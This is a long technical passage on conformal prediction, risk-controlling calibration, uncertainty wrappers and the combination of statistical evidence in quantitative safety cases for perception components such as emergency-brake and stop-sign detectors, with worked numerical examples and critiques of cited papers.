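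An equivalent calculation gives each answer a p-value of (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the answer's own. The set contains the answers whose p-value exceeds α. For the hard image, two calibration scores are at least 0.65, so "cyclist" has a p-value of 3/20 = 0.15 and is in the set. "Car" has a p-value of 2/20 = 0.10 and is excluded. The 0.15 measures how unusual the score would be if "cyclist" were the true answer, not the probability that the object is a cyclist.

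For a distance estimator, the score can be the absolute error. If the 18th smallest of 19 errors is 2.4 metres, an estimate of 20 metres becomes the interval from 17.6 to 22.4 metres.

A score can also count errors in only one direction, which is useful when only those errors are dangerous. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a learned function to predict how well a backup controller can keep a system away from failure. The score is the amount by which the function overestimates this safety margin, or zero if it underestimates it. Subtracting the threshold from a new prediction gives a lower bound on the margin.

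### Valid sets and useful sets

Suppose a distance estimator ignores its input and always outputs 50 metres, while the true distances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 metres. With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is about 45 metres on average, so a typical interval runs from 5 to 95 metres. These intervals have the 90% coverage that the theorem guarantees, but they are too wide for a car to use in deciding when to brake.

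Reporting 90% coverage says little about how good a model is, because the figure mostly reflects the developer's choice of α. The quality of the model shows in the size of the sets, so a safety case should report the average set size alongside the coverage, and preferably the distribution of sizes. In the four-class example, an average of 1.3 answers could mean that 70% of the sets have one answer and 30% have two, or that 90% have one answer and 10% have all four. A set with all four answers gives the system no information.

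A warning system for test pilots also shows that validity and usefulness are separate. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) simulated flights with randomly chosen aircraft parameters and collected 50 that became unsafe. They used the conformal rank formula to set an alert threshold so that, among flights that become unsafe, the share without an alert a quarter of a second beforehand should stay below a chosen limit. They compared five scores, repeating the procedure on ten such collections and testing on 500 flights. The miss rates stayed within the limit for four scores and slightly exceeded it for the fifth, which they attribute to the small number of repetitions. The scores differed in how often they raised false alarms on safe flights. Predicting the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead led to fewer false alarms than using only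 current measurements. The experiment was entirely in simulation, so it shows little about how closely the simulated aircraft resemble real ones.

### Full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction withholds the calibration cases from training, which can make the model worse and the sets larger. Full conformal prediction uses all the labelled data for both training and calibration. For each candidate answer, developers add the new input with that answer to the data, retrain the model, and score all n + 1 cases. They keep the answer if its score is no larger than the k-th smallest of the other scores. When the candidate is the true answer, training treats the new case like the rest, so the rank argument applies and the guarantee is again 1 − α. This requires a training procedure that doesn't depend on the order of the data. The method takes one training run per candidate answer for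 every new input, or 4,000 runs for 1,000 images and four classes. Shortcuts exist for some simple models such as linear regression, but Nguyen, Barber and colleagues call the method computationally infeasible for deep neural networks in *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*. Feldman and colleagues could use full conformal prediction because their classifier only compares a new case with stored ones.

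### Cross-validation variants

Cross-validation is a compromise between the two. Developers divide the data into, say, ten parts and train ten models, each without one of the parts. Each case gets its score from the model trained without it, so all the data contribute to both training and calibration. The jackknife+ method leaves out one case at a time, so n cases require n training runs. For a new input, it combines the predictions of all n models with each model's error on its left-out case. The simple rank argument no longer works, because the scores come from different models and the new case has no single score to rank. Nguyen and colleagues write that jackknife+ uses the data much more efficiently than the split method but somewhat weakens the guarantee. Its proven minimum coverage is 1 − 2α, so a user who sets α to 0.1 can claim only 80%, even though the actual coverage is often close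 to 90%. A safety case has to use the proven figure or support a higher one with separate test data.

### Adaptive scores

With the absolute error as the score, every interval has the same width, whether the input is a clear view at noon or a shape in fog. An adaptive score allows the width to vary. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the scaled residual

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / σ(x),

where f(x) is the prediction and σ(x) is an estimate of the typical error for inputs like x. The interval becomes f(x) ± q·σ(x). Another option, conformalized quantile regression, starts from a model that directly predicts a lower and an upper limit. The score is the distance by which the true value falls outside these limits, and is negative if it falls inside. If the model predicts 18 to 23 metres and q is 0.5, the interval becomes 17.5 to 23.5 metres. A negative q would shrink it. Both scores require an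 additional model, which has to be trained without the calibration cases. They keep the guarantee of 1 − α on average, but they do not guarantee it separately for foggy scenes, however well the widths seem to follow the difficulty.

### An ensemble's spread as the score

The estimate σ(x) can come from an ensemble. For the three networks that estimated a distance at 18, 20 and 22 metres, σ(x) would be the ensemble's standard deviation of about 1.9 metres. Developers compute the scaled residual for every calibration case and take the k-th smallest as q. If q is 2, the interval is 20 ± 3.8 metres. For an input on which the three networks agreed, the standard deviation would be 1 metre and the interval 20 ± 2 metres. The spread from Monte Carlo dropout or a Laplace approximation would work the same way. For classification, the score can be one minus the ensemble's average probability.

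q also shows how well calibrated the ensemble was. If its errors followed a normal distribution with the stated standard deviation, 90% of them would lie within 1.64 standard deviations. A q of 2, from a reasonably large calibration set, would suggest that the ensemble understated its errors, and multiplying by q corrects this on average. This correction doesn't help with an input on which all the networks make the same mistake. The interval for that input would be narrow and miss the true value, while wider intervals elsewhere kept the average coverage at 90%.

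The proof applies unchanged if developers combine the networks first and then calibrate the combination. Tabbara and colleagues instead calibrate each member of their ensemble separately. Their system keeps its normal controller as long as at least one member's lower bound on the safety margin is positive, so it relies on the most optimistic bound. With five members, each wrong at most 10% of the time, the chance that at least one bound is too high could be as much as 50%, so the individual 90% guarantees do not carry over to the combined controller. They run a second conformal calibration on complete runs of the final system, mainly because switching between controllers changes the situations the system meets. This second calibration treats the whole ensemble and its switching rule as one model, so its guarantee does not depend on the individual bounds.

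## From a coverage guarantee to a safety claim

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α, but the safety case for an emergency brake needs a limit on missed pedestrians, such as a miss in at most one encounter in 1,000. The coverage guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developers could have collected, and over inputs that differ in difficulty and danger. It also treats every prediction set that omits the correct answer as equally bad. Developers can narrow each of these gaps, but usually need more labelled data.

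### The calibration set actually used

Suppose 1,000 teams each collect 100 calibration cases from the same population and set a threshold for 90% coverage. Averaged over the teams, coverage is at least 90%, but some teams draw easy cases by chance and set their threshold too low. A car manufacturer is like a single team, because all its cars use the same threshold.

If the cases are independent and the scores are continuous, the coverage of one particular threshold follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, where k is the threshold's rank among the n calibration scores. The threshold's coverage is the share of the population with a lower score. When this share is calculated for every calibration score, the results are n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the k-th smallest of them has this Beta distribution.

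| | 100 calibration cases | 1,000 calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the threshold for α = 0.1 | 91 | 901 |
| Average coverage | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| 5th percentile of coverage | 84.8% | 88.4% |
| Rank needed for 90% coverage at 95% confidence | 96 | 916 |
| Average coverage at that rank | 95.0% | 91.5% |

At 95% confidence, a team can therefore claim coverage of at least 84.8% with 100 cases and at least 88.4% with 1,000.

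Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose making this the guarantee. The user sets a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and the method finds the lowest rank that achieves both. They work on fast approximations of engineering simulations, where each calibration case can take substantial resources to produce. With 100 cases and the usual 90% target, they find that nearly half of conformal predictors have actual coverage below 90%, and about 10% have coverage below 86%. Their method gives wider intervals, as the higher ranks in the table imply, but the difference shrinks as the calibration set grows. They confirmed the Beta formula on 10,000 simulated calibration sets with a known error distribution, which doesn't show that real calibration data meet the formula's assumptions.

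The two-part form of the guarantee is older. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves it for independent cases and connects it to the classical theory of tolerance regions. He also gives a simpler formula, in which the coverage that a user can claim at confidence 1 − δ is

1 − α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses a bound of this form because its controller keeps one calibration set throughout operation. The bound is simple, but it gives a weaker guarantee for small samples. With 100 calibration cases and α = 0.1, it supports a claim of only 77.8% coverage at 95% confidence, compared with 84.8% from the Beta distribution.

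### Coverage for a particular kind of input

Overall coverage can also be high when coverage of a small group is poor. Suppose 2% of a component's inputs show pedestrians at night. Coverage of 46% for those inputs and 96% for the rest still gives 95% overall, since 0.98 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.46 = 0.95. Collecting more calibration data of the same kind would not reveal this, because it only makes the average more precise.

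Differences of this size occur in practice. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applied standard conformal prediction with a 90% target to 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Coverage was 89.8% overall, 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs. *SimplexUQ* (You, Shi and Ou, 2026) grouped the small photographs in CIFAR-10 by how evenly the classifier spread its probability over the possible answers. Coverage was 90.0% overall and 54.2% in the worst group. When the task was to predict people's ages from photographs of their faces, coverage in the worst group was 41.0%.

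Ideally, coverage would be at least 1 − α for each individual input. Vovk proves that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible data distribution. For numerical predictions, a method with this guarantee would have to give an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly. For classification, it would have to include each possible answer in the set with probability at least 1 − α. With four answers and a 90% target, the set would contain at least 3.6 answers on average.

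An image from the road almost never matches a calibration image exactly. Without assumptions about the distribution, the true answer could behave quite differently for this image than for similar ones, and no amount of data from similar images would rule that out. Developers can avoid this problem by assuming, for example, that the distribution changes smoothly from one input to the next. The safety case then has to support that assumption, which is hard to do for camera images.

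*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies the weaker requirement of 1 − α coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A simple way to meet it is to ask for overall coverage of 1 − αδ. Even if every miss fell within one such group, that group's miss rate would be at most α. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, the overall target is 99.5%. For groups of 2%, such as the pedestrians at night, it is 99.9%.

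Barber and colleagues show that essentially no method can achieve this with shorter intervals if the guarantee must hold for all groups and all distributions. They consider the simple solution unsatisfactory because its intervals are so wide. It may be more useful in a safety case than they suggest, since its guarantee also covers groups that nobody thought to list, provided they are large enough.

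A weaker statement follows from average coverage alone. If the average miss probability is 5%, at most 10% of inputs can have a miss probability of 50% or more, because otherwise the average would be higher. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) develops lower bounds on the coverage of individual inputs that hold with a stated probability and without assumptions about the distribution. Such bounds limit how common badly covered inputs are, but they do not identify which inputs those are. The pedestrians in the example, with a miss rate of 54%, make up less than 10% of inputs, so the limit allows them to be covered this badly.

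### Calibration by class or group

Developers can still get guarantees for a limited list of groups they choose beforehand, despite the impossibility results. In Vovk's version of the method, each group has its own threshold, calculated only from the calibration cases in that group. Groups can depend on the input, such as day and night, or on the true answer. The true answer for a new input is unknown, so the method compares each candidate answer's score with the threshold for that answer's class. For example, "pedestrian" enters the set if its score is no higher than the pedestrian threshold.

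Calibrating by class brings the guarantee much closer to a safety requirement. The miss rate for the class "pedestrian" is the share of pedestrians whose prediction set omits "pedestrian", counting only those for whom the detector produced a set. Each class can also have its own α. A team could allow 1% misses for pedestrians and 10% for parked cars, which would keep the sets smaller than if the 1% limit applied to every class.

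A separate guarantee for each group requires enough calibration data from each group. With α = 0.05, a group with fewer than 19 calibration cases has no finite threshold, so a class that small would appear in every prediction set. If pedestrians at night make up 2% of inputs, collecting 19 of them takes about 950 randomly chosen inputs, and collecting 1,000 takes about 50,000. Developers can reduce these numbers by recording extra night scenes, since the argument needs exchangeability only within the group. But the extra scenes have to resemble the night scenes that the cars will meet.

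A class that meets the minimum number of calibration cases can still have an unreliable threshold. Ding and colleagues give the example of a class with 10 calibration cases and a 90% target. Its coverage follows a Beta(10, 1) distribution, so it has a 10.7% chance of being below 80%. Among 1,000 classes of this size, one would expect about 107 to be below 80%, even though the method guarantees 90% coverage for each class on average over calibration sets.

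"Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes" proposes calibrating clusters of classes together. The method uses part of the calibration data to find classes with similar score distributions and the rest to set one threshold per cluster. In experiments on four image datasets with 100 to 1,000 classes, it often outperformed both one threshold for all classes and a separate threshold for each class when data were limited. The guarantee applies to each cluster as a whole, and it extends to a single class only if the score distributions within the cluster are the same. Classes with too few cases to cluster get a threshold calculated from all the calibration data. This is a sensible compromise for a photo collection, but in a safety argument the rarest classes may be the ones that most need their own guarantee.

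Groups can also overlap, as "night", "rain" and "pedestrian" do. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, replace the single threshold with a function of the input, fitted so that coverage is correct in every listed group at once. In the basic version of their method, coverage for a group G lies between 1 − α and

1 − α + (number of groups)/((n + 1) · P(G)),

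where P(G) is the group's share of the population. The upper limit matters because excess coverage usually means larger sets. With 20 groups, 1,000 calibration cases and a group share of 2%, the permitted excess is about 1, so the method could satisfy the guarantee for that group by including every answer. With 50,000 cases the excess is at most 0.02.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a coverage bound for groups that depend on both the input and the true answer. The bound holds with high probability over calibration sets, and its error term is inversely proportional to the group's share. For a 2% group, 50,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, one part of this term is already about 0.6 at 95% confidence, so the bound is uninformative. Calibrating separately on the group's roughly 1,000 cases would support a claim of 88.4% coverage. General bounds can be far looser than a direct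 calculation for the one group that a safety case is about.

In a study by You and colleagues, calibrating by group on CIFAR-10 raised coverage in the worst group from 54.2% to 88.6% and increased the average radius of the sets by 23%. On the face photographs, the average radius fell by 40%, since a single threshold had made the sets unnecessarily large for many people. Using a separate threshold for each group brought coverage closer to the target in 23 of 24 combinations of task and grouping. These tests used the same groups for calibration and evaluation, which favours the method. When the researchers evaluated it on overlapping groups, a different method did better on 5 of 12 tasks.

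Good results for day and night therefore provide little evidence about wheelchair users. The list of groups should come from the hazard analysis, and the safety case should treat a missing group as an assurance deficit. Protection against an unlucky calibration set does not solve this problem. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that most guarantees for a fixed set of data still average over the test inputs. A claim about night-time pedestrians at 95% confidence requires both a separate threshold for that group and a Beta calculation that uses the number of cases in it.

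### Very small failure rates

A target of one miss in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration cases, but this minimum supports only a claim about the average miss rate over calibration sets. The threshold is then the largest calibration score, and there is about a 37% chance (0.999999^999,999) that its actual miss rate exceeds one in a million. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about three million cases, the same number that a plain test campaign without failures would need.

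The numbers agree because both calculations use the chance that n independent cases all avoid a rare event. Vovk notes that his guarantee resembles the usual error bound from held-out test data, and adds that several researchers have found that bound surprisingly hard to beat. Conformal prediction does not get around the limits of testing for very low failure rates. If the model is poor, a test campaign would record failures, while conformal calibration would raise the threshold until the prediction sets were large enough to reach the required coverage.

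At these rates the prediction sets may well become useless. If one label in 10,000 is wrong, a million calibration cases contain about 100 wrong labels, and an accurate classifier will give most of them very high nonconformity scores. The largest score would probably come from a labelling mistake, and a threshold that high would let nearly every answer into the set.

The choice of formula also matters much more at 99.9% coverage than at 90%. At 95% confidence, the exact calculation requires 2,995 cases, while the square-root formula requires about 1.5 million because its correction must be smaller than the permitted miss rate of 0.001.

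### Missing the truth and causing harm

Many misses are harmless. If the set for a van contains only "lorry", the car will probably brake the same way. Harm can also occur when the set contains the truth. An interval of 18 to 60 metres covers a pedestrian at 19 metres, but a planner that used the midpoint would brake far too late.

To account for this, developers can assign a loss to each case. A missed pedestrian might have a loss of 1 and a van mistaken for a lorry a loss of 0.01. Developers can then use one of three methods to choose a setting, such as a threshold, that keeps the average loss below a limit α.

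*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) generalises the guarantee to losses of this kind. One application is classification in which some mistakes are more serious than others. The method uses a family of sets that grow with a parameter λ, so that the loss never increases as λ increases. For each λ, it uses the calibration data to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average loss. It then selects the smallest λ for which this bound, and the bound for every larger λ, is below α. With the stated confidence, the average loss on future cases is at most α.

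*Learn then Test* (2021) treats the problem as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate setting, the hypothesis is that the average loss exceeds α, and developers may use the setting only if the calibration data reject this hypothesis. The method corrects for the number of settings tested and provides a guarantee at a stated confidence level. It does not require the loss to fall as the prediction sets grow.

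Conformal risk control selects the smallest λ that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration cases and B is the largest possible loss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction. As *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes in comparing the three, conformal risk control bounds only an expected value. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) specifies that this expectation runs over the calibration data as well as the new case, so an unlucky calibration set can lead to a higher average loss in operation.

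The practical difference is large. Suppose a team has 1,000 independent calibration cases, each with a loss of 0 or 1, and wants an average loss of at most 1%.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Losses allowed in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Average loss, averaged over calibration sets | 9 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Average loss, at 95% confidence | 4 |
| Learn then Test, ten settings | Average loss, at 95% confidence | 2 |

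The second row uses the exact binomial bound. The last row divides the 5% error allowance equally among the ten tests, which is the simplest correction. Four losses would be allowed again if the settings were tested in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the most cautious and stopping at the first failure. The guarantees at a stated confidence level are usually the relevant ones for a safety case about one released product.

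*Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration* (2026) lists two further conditions for conformal risk control. The loss must be bounded and never increase as the sets become more conservative, and the most conservative setting must have a loss of at most α in every case. An emergency brake may fail both conditions. Larger sets lead to more braking for pedestrians who are not there, and unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. A loss that counts these collisions as well as collisions with pedestrians can rise as the sets grow, and even the most conservative setting can cause harm. Learn then Test can handle such a loss, although it may find no acceptable setting.

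The choice of what counts as a case also matters. In the 2026 study on interatomic potentials, the task is to decide when to send a molecule to a computationally demanding quantum-mechanical calculation. Each molecule contributes one loss, so only the molecules have to be exchangeable. A team with video data could similarly assign one loss to each encounter, for example 1 if the component misses the pedestrian for more than half a second. The sample size would then be the number of encounters instead of the number of frames.

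As with coverage, the calibration data must not influence the family of settings. *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?* (2026) uses conformal risk control to decide which safety constraints an electricity-grid optimisation has to enforce. A miss occurs if a new grid configuration makes an omitted constraint relevant. The miss rate reached 16.4%, despite a 5% limit, when the same configurations were used to rank the constraints and to calibrate. The paper therefore uses separate data for ranking, calibration and testing.

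A component can meet a limit on average loss, as it can meet an overall coverage target, and still fail often on one group of inputs. If a missed pedestrian has a loss of 1, every other error has a loss of 0, and pedestrians make up 2% of inputs, an average loss of 1% would allow the component to miss half of the pedestrians. A safety claim about pedestrians needs a limit on the average loss over encounters with pedestrians.

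### Coverage as a target for decisions

Some researchers object that coverage is the wrong target when someone has to act on the prediction. Ding and colleagues describe a system that reads head scans and gives doctors sets of possible diagnoses with 90% coverage. The sets might include common, fairly benign diagnoses such as "normal" and "concussion" but never a brain haemorrhage. The coverage figure would still be correct, but a doctor who relied on the sets would miss the patients in most danger. Calibration by class would fix this, given enough haemorrhage scans.

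A harder problem arises when the system itself chooses which inputs to act on. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) describes adding a conformal safety margin to a learned model of a constraint. With this margin, the probability that a randomly drawn candidate passes the corrected check but violates the real constraint is at most α. The guarantee does not cover a candidate that an optimiser selects because it looks best. An optimiser tends to find places where the model makes the constraint look looser than it is, because these errors leave room for apparently better designs. Its choices are therefore not exchangeable with random calibration cases. A motion planner that searches for the fastest safe path could exploit errors in the same way.

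Defenders of conformal methods can reply that the calculation can be applied to risks other than coverage. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which concerns clinical decisions, observes that risk-control tools can evaluate many kinds of decision policies. It lists methods that optimise the prediction set and the resulting action together, and others that define risk separately for each action taken. Its own procedure tests candidate policies for coverage on one part of the data and for severe errors in the chosen action on another, then selects among them by loss. Averages are still a problem when risk is measured on actions instead of sets, because a policy that rarely makes severe errors overall can still make them often in a small subgroup.

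The mathematics in this reply seems right, but the reply requires developers to know the decision rule when they calibrate. A supplier who sells a perception component to several carmakers may not know how each planner will use its output. Coverage by class is then a reasonable guarantee for the supplier to offer, and each carmaker has to calibrate or test the complete system. If the planner changes which situations the car meets, the test cases have to be complete runs with the planner in control, like those in the second calibration by Tabbara and colleagues.

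## Combining uncertainty evidence in a quantitative safety argument

Developers rarely rely on one piece of evidence to show that a component meets a quantitative safety target. They have a failure rate from testing, perhaps a runtime monitor that catches some failures, and an estimate of how often the component will meet untested conditions. The target is a single probability, so they need to combine this evidence without overstating the component's safety.

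### The uncertainty wrapper

Kläs and Sembach proposed the uncertainty wrapper in 2019, and the decision tree that Groß and colleagues used for traffic signs belongs to a wrapper of this kind. A wrapper is separate software around a model, which it treats as a black box. For each prediction, it calculates an upper bound on the probability that the prediction is wrong. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates for AI*, describe its parts. Developers build one roughly as follows:

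1. They list factors that make the task harder, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and choose a way to measure each one, for example a rain sensor.
2. They train a decision tree to predict from these measurements whether the model's answer is correct. Each leaf of the tree groups situations with similar error rates, for instance rain with the pedestrian more than 15 metres away.
3. They run new labelled data from the application scope through the finished tree, count the errors in each leaf, and calculate a binomial upper bound at a chosen confidence level.
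4. They add a scope model, which estimates the probability that an input lies outside the application scope. It might compare the car's GPS position with the permitted region.

In a leaf with 1,000 calibration cases and 5 errors, the observed error rate is 0.5%. The upper bound is 1.05% at 95% confidence and 1.9% at 99.99%.

An engineer can read the tree and check whether it makes sense. However, the bound jumps at the edge of a leaf, so a pedestrian at 15.1 metres may get a very different bound from one at 14.9 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother replacements on simulated pedestrian scenes. All five removed the jumps to some extent, but they were harder to interpret and took more computation. Random forests, which average many trees, looked most promising by Brier score. But a smoothed estimate no longer refers to one group of cases with counted errors, so the binomial bound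 does not automatically carry over. For a safety case, the plain tree is probably the better choice despite its jumps.

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, built wrappers for four neural networks that identify types of white blood cell. They used 99% confidence and removed leaves with fewer than 200 calibration cases for one network and fewer than 50 for the others. Leaf size limits how low the upper bound on the error rate can be. At this confidence level, a leaf with no errors gives a bound of 2.3% with 200 cases and 8.8% with 50.

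The 2.29 million cells in the calibration data came from only 33 donors. Like the repeated photographs of traffic signs, cells from one donor are not independent, so the bounds are probably too low for a new patient. Jöckel and colleagues also left out the scope model because all the samples came from the intended scope. But all the donors were healthy, and doctors use these measurements to diagnose immune disorders. A safety case would have to record the lack of data from patients with these disorders as an assurance deficit.

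### Wrapper bounds and conformal coverage

Jöckel and colleagues chose the wrapper because their networks give a single yes-or-no answer for each cell. The wrapper keeps that answer and varies the bound on its error probability, whereas conformal prediction fixes the miss rate and varies the size of the prediction set.

The difference matters when a system acts only on unambiguous answers. Suppose a conformal method for a two-class task has 90% coverage, and 60% of its sets contain one answer while 40% contain both. Sets with both answers always contain the correct one, so all the misses are among the single-answer sets, and one in six of those (10/60) is wrong. A wrapper directly bounds the error rate of the answers in each leaf, which is closer to what is needed for deciding whether the system should act.

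A wrapper's bound also holds at a stated confidence level for the calibration set actually used, whereas standard conformal coverage is an average over calibration sets. Developers can remove this difference by using the Beta distribution to choose the conformal threshold, and they can calibrate a separate threshold for each leaf. Both guarantees then rest on much the same evidence, a count of calibration cases in each leaf, and both fail if a leaf's cases in operation are unlike those in calibration.

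A wrapper's confidence level applies to each leaf separately. If a tree has 20 leaves with bounds at 99% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 20%. A claim about the whole tree therefore needs a higher confidence level for each leaf. At 99.99% per leaf, all 20 bounds hold with at least 99.8% confidence.

### The stop-sign calculation

A wrapper bounds the error probability of one prediction, but a safety target usually limits failures over all uses of a component. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue* (Kläs, Jöckel et al., 2022) criticizes existing safety arguments for quantifying test results but treating runtime monitors, use outside the intended scope and data quality only qualitatively. Developers may therefore reject a component that its monitor makes safe enough, or accept one whose test labels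 are poor.

Their example is a component that looks for stop signs in camera images from public streets in Germany. A safety violation occurs when an image shows a stop sign, the component reports none, and it gives no warning that it may be wrong. The probability of this must be at most 0.002, at a confidence level of 0.9999. The formulas below use these symbols:

- f is the upper bound on the failure rate within the application scope, from testing.
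- o is the probability that the component is operating outside that scope.
- m is the lower bound on the share of in-scope failures that a runtime monitor flags.
- g is the share of out-of-scope cases that a scope check detects.

**Testing alone.** If the component never leaves its scope, its failure rate f must be at most 0.002. On 100,000 test images with stop signs, Kläs and colleagues allow fewer than 149 failures, so the observed rate must be about a quarter below the target.

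**Use outside the scope.** The car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. The requirement becomes

f(1 − o) + o ≤ 0.002.

They set o to 0.0005 and would estimate it from fleet locations, recorded images and the rate at which signs have changed. This lowers the permitted f to 0.0015/0.9995, or about 0.0015.

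**A runtime monitor.** A failure rate near 0.002 would produce about 200 failures in the test. Suppose the monitor flags 85 of them. The observed share is 42.5%, but the lower bound at 0.9999 confidence is only about 0.30. Kläs and colleagues then write

f(1 − o − m) + o ≤ 0.002,

which raises the permitted f to 0.0015/0.6995, or about 0.0021.

If trips outside Germany make up half of the out-of-scope cases and a GPS scope check detects 99% of those trips, the check detects a fraction g = 0.495 of all out-of-scope cases. The last term then shrinks to o(1 − g), and the permitted f rises to about 0.0025.

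Kläs and colleagues assume that every labelling error hides a real failure. With a labelling error rate of 0.001, the failure rate measured on the test labels therefore has to be 0.001 lower in every case than it would with error-free labels.

| Evidence included | Permitted f | Failures allowed in 100,000 images | Permitted f with label errors | Failures allowed with label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
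| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 148 | 0.0010 | 63 |
| Use outside the scope | 0.0015 | about 105 | 0.0005 | about 25 |
| Runtime monitor | 0.0021 | about 160 | 0.0011 | about 75 |
| GPS check | 0.0025 | about 190 | 0.0015 | about 105 |

Each row keeps the terms from the rows above it. Kläs and colleagues give the two counts in the first row, and the others follow from the same kind of binomial bound.

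### Checking the stop-sign calculation

The model in the example would not meet its target. With 200 failures in 100,000 images, the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.9999 confidence is about 0.0026, which exceeds both 0.0021 and 0.0025. Putting 0.0026 into the formula gives a violation probability of about 0.0023 without the GPS check and just under 0.0021 with it. The paper uses the 200 failures only to calculate m, but a team that followed the example and saw 200 failures would have to reject the component.

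The team can get a tighter result from the same data by bounding the rate of unflagged failures directly. If the monitor flagged 85 of the 200 failures, it missed 115, which gives a bound of about 0.0016. The violation probability is then about 0.0021 without the GPS check and 0.0019 with it, so the component would meet the target if its labels were perfect. The result improves because the calculation no longer multiplies two pessimistic bounds, which assumes bad luck in both the failure count and the monitor's performance. The team would have to set the monitor's threshold before the test.

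The formula that Kläs and colleagues give for the monitor also omits the product om, so it understates the risk. The probability of an in-scope failure that the monitor misses is f(1 − o)(1 − m), which multiplies out to f(1 − o − m + om). In the example, the difference is about 0.0000003 and does not affect the rounded limits, but it would matter for a component that often leaves its scope. With o = 0.1 and m = 0.9, their factor is zero, which would mean that the monitor misses no in-scope failures, while the correct factor is 0.09. The full product is never negative, so their condition that m must not exceed 1 − o is unnecessary.

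The confidence level also needs correcting. The formula uses two statistical bounds, f and m, each at a confidence level of 0.9999. Each bound has a probability of at most 0.0001 of being wrong, so by the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 0.0002, even though both come from the same test. The combined claim therefore has a confidence level of at least 0.9998, not the 0.9999 that Kläs and colleagues state. To reach 0.9999, a team could calculate each bound at 0.99995 or use the direct count of unflagged failures, which needs only one bound.

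The remaining inputs rely partly or wholly on judgement. Kläs and colleagues ask that expert estimates be pessimistic enough for the chosen confidence level. If o, g and the labelling error rate were all bounds with confidence 0.9999, the five bounds together would hold with confidence 0.9995. But nobody can check whether an expert who claims to be 99.99% sure is wrong only once in 10,000 times.

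The result is sensitive to these judgements. If o were 0.002 instead of 0.0005, then without a scope check the component would fail the target even if it never missed a sign in testing. Kläs and colleagues also make o increase with time, because roads and signs change, so the safety argument is valid only for a limited period. With the direct count and the GPS check, it would no longer hold once o reached about 0.0008.

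The labelling error rate has to be calculated over images that contain a stop sign, because the dangerous error is a real sign that annotators recorded as absent. If one image in 100 shows a stop sign and annotators mislabel 0.1% of all images, the errors could affect up to 10% of the stop signs. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the error rate from disagreement between annotators, but this misses signs that all of them overlook. The formula also doesn't account for other data problems, such as correlation between images, which would arise if the car photographed each sign several times.

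### Why advanced scope detectors get no credit

The GPS check lowers the calculated risk, but the formula does not include more advanced detectors, such as those that measure how much an input resembles the test data. Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify a detection rate for them, because no representative sample of out-of-scope inputs exists. Developers can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm on in-scope images and compare detectors on chosen datasets. But a detector that recognised 95% of French street scenes might still miss a new sign design or a type of vehicle that does not exist yet.

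A GPS check avoids this problem because it addresses one known cause. Developers can estimate how often cars leave Germany and how often the receiver gives the wrong country. They still have to judge what share of all out-of-scope cases this cause accounts for, and the 50% in the example includes a guess about causes nobody has thought of.

Kläs and colleagues recommend using advanced detectors anyway, as a last line of defence. This seems right, but it means the quantitative target gives developers no reason to install one. The reason has to come from another branch of their assurance case, which argues that they have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

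### Subjective logic

The stop-sign formula needs every piece of evidence to be a probability of some event. Much of the evidence about a model, such as its calibration or the range of conditions in its test data, does not fit easily into such a formula. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) note that it is often unclear how such metrics relate to safety requirements. They use subjective logic, a calculus that divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

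belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

With the usual neutral prior, each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution for the success probability.

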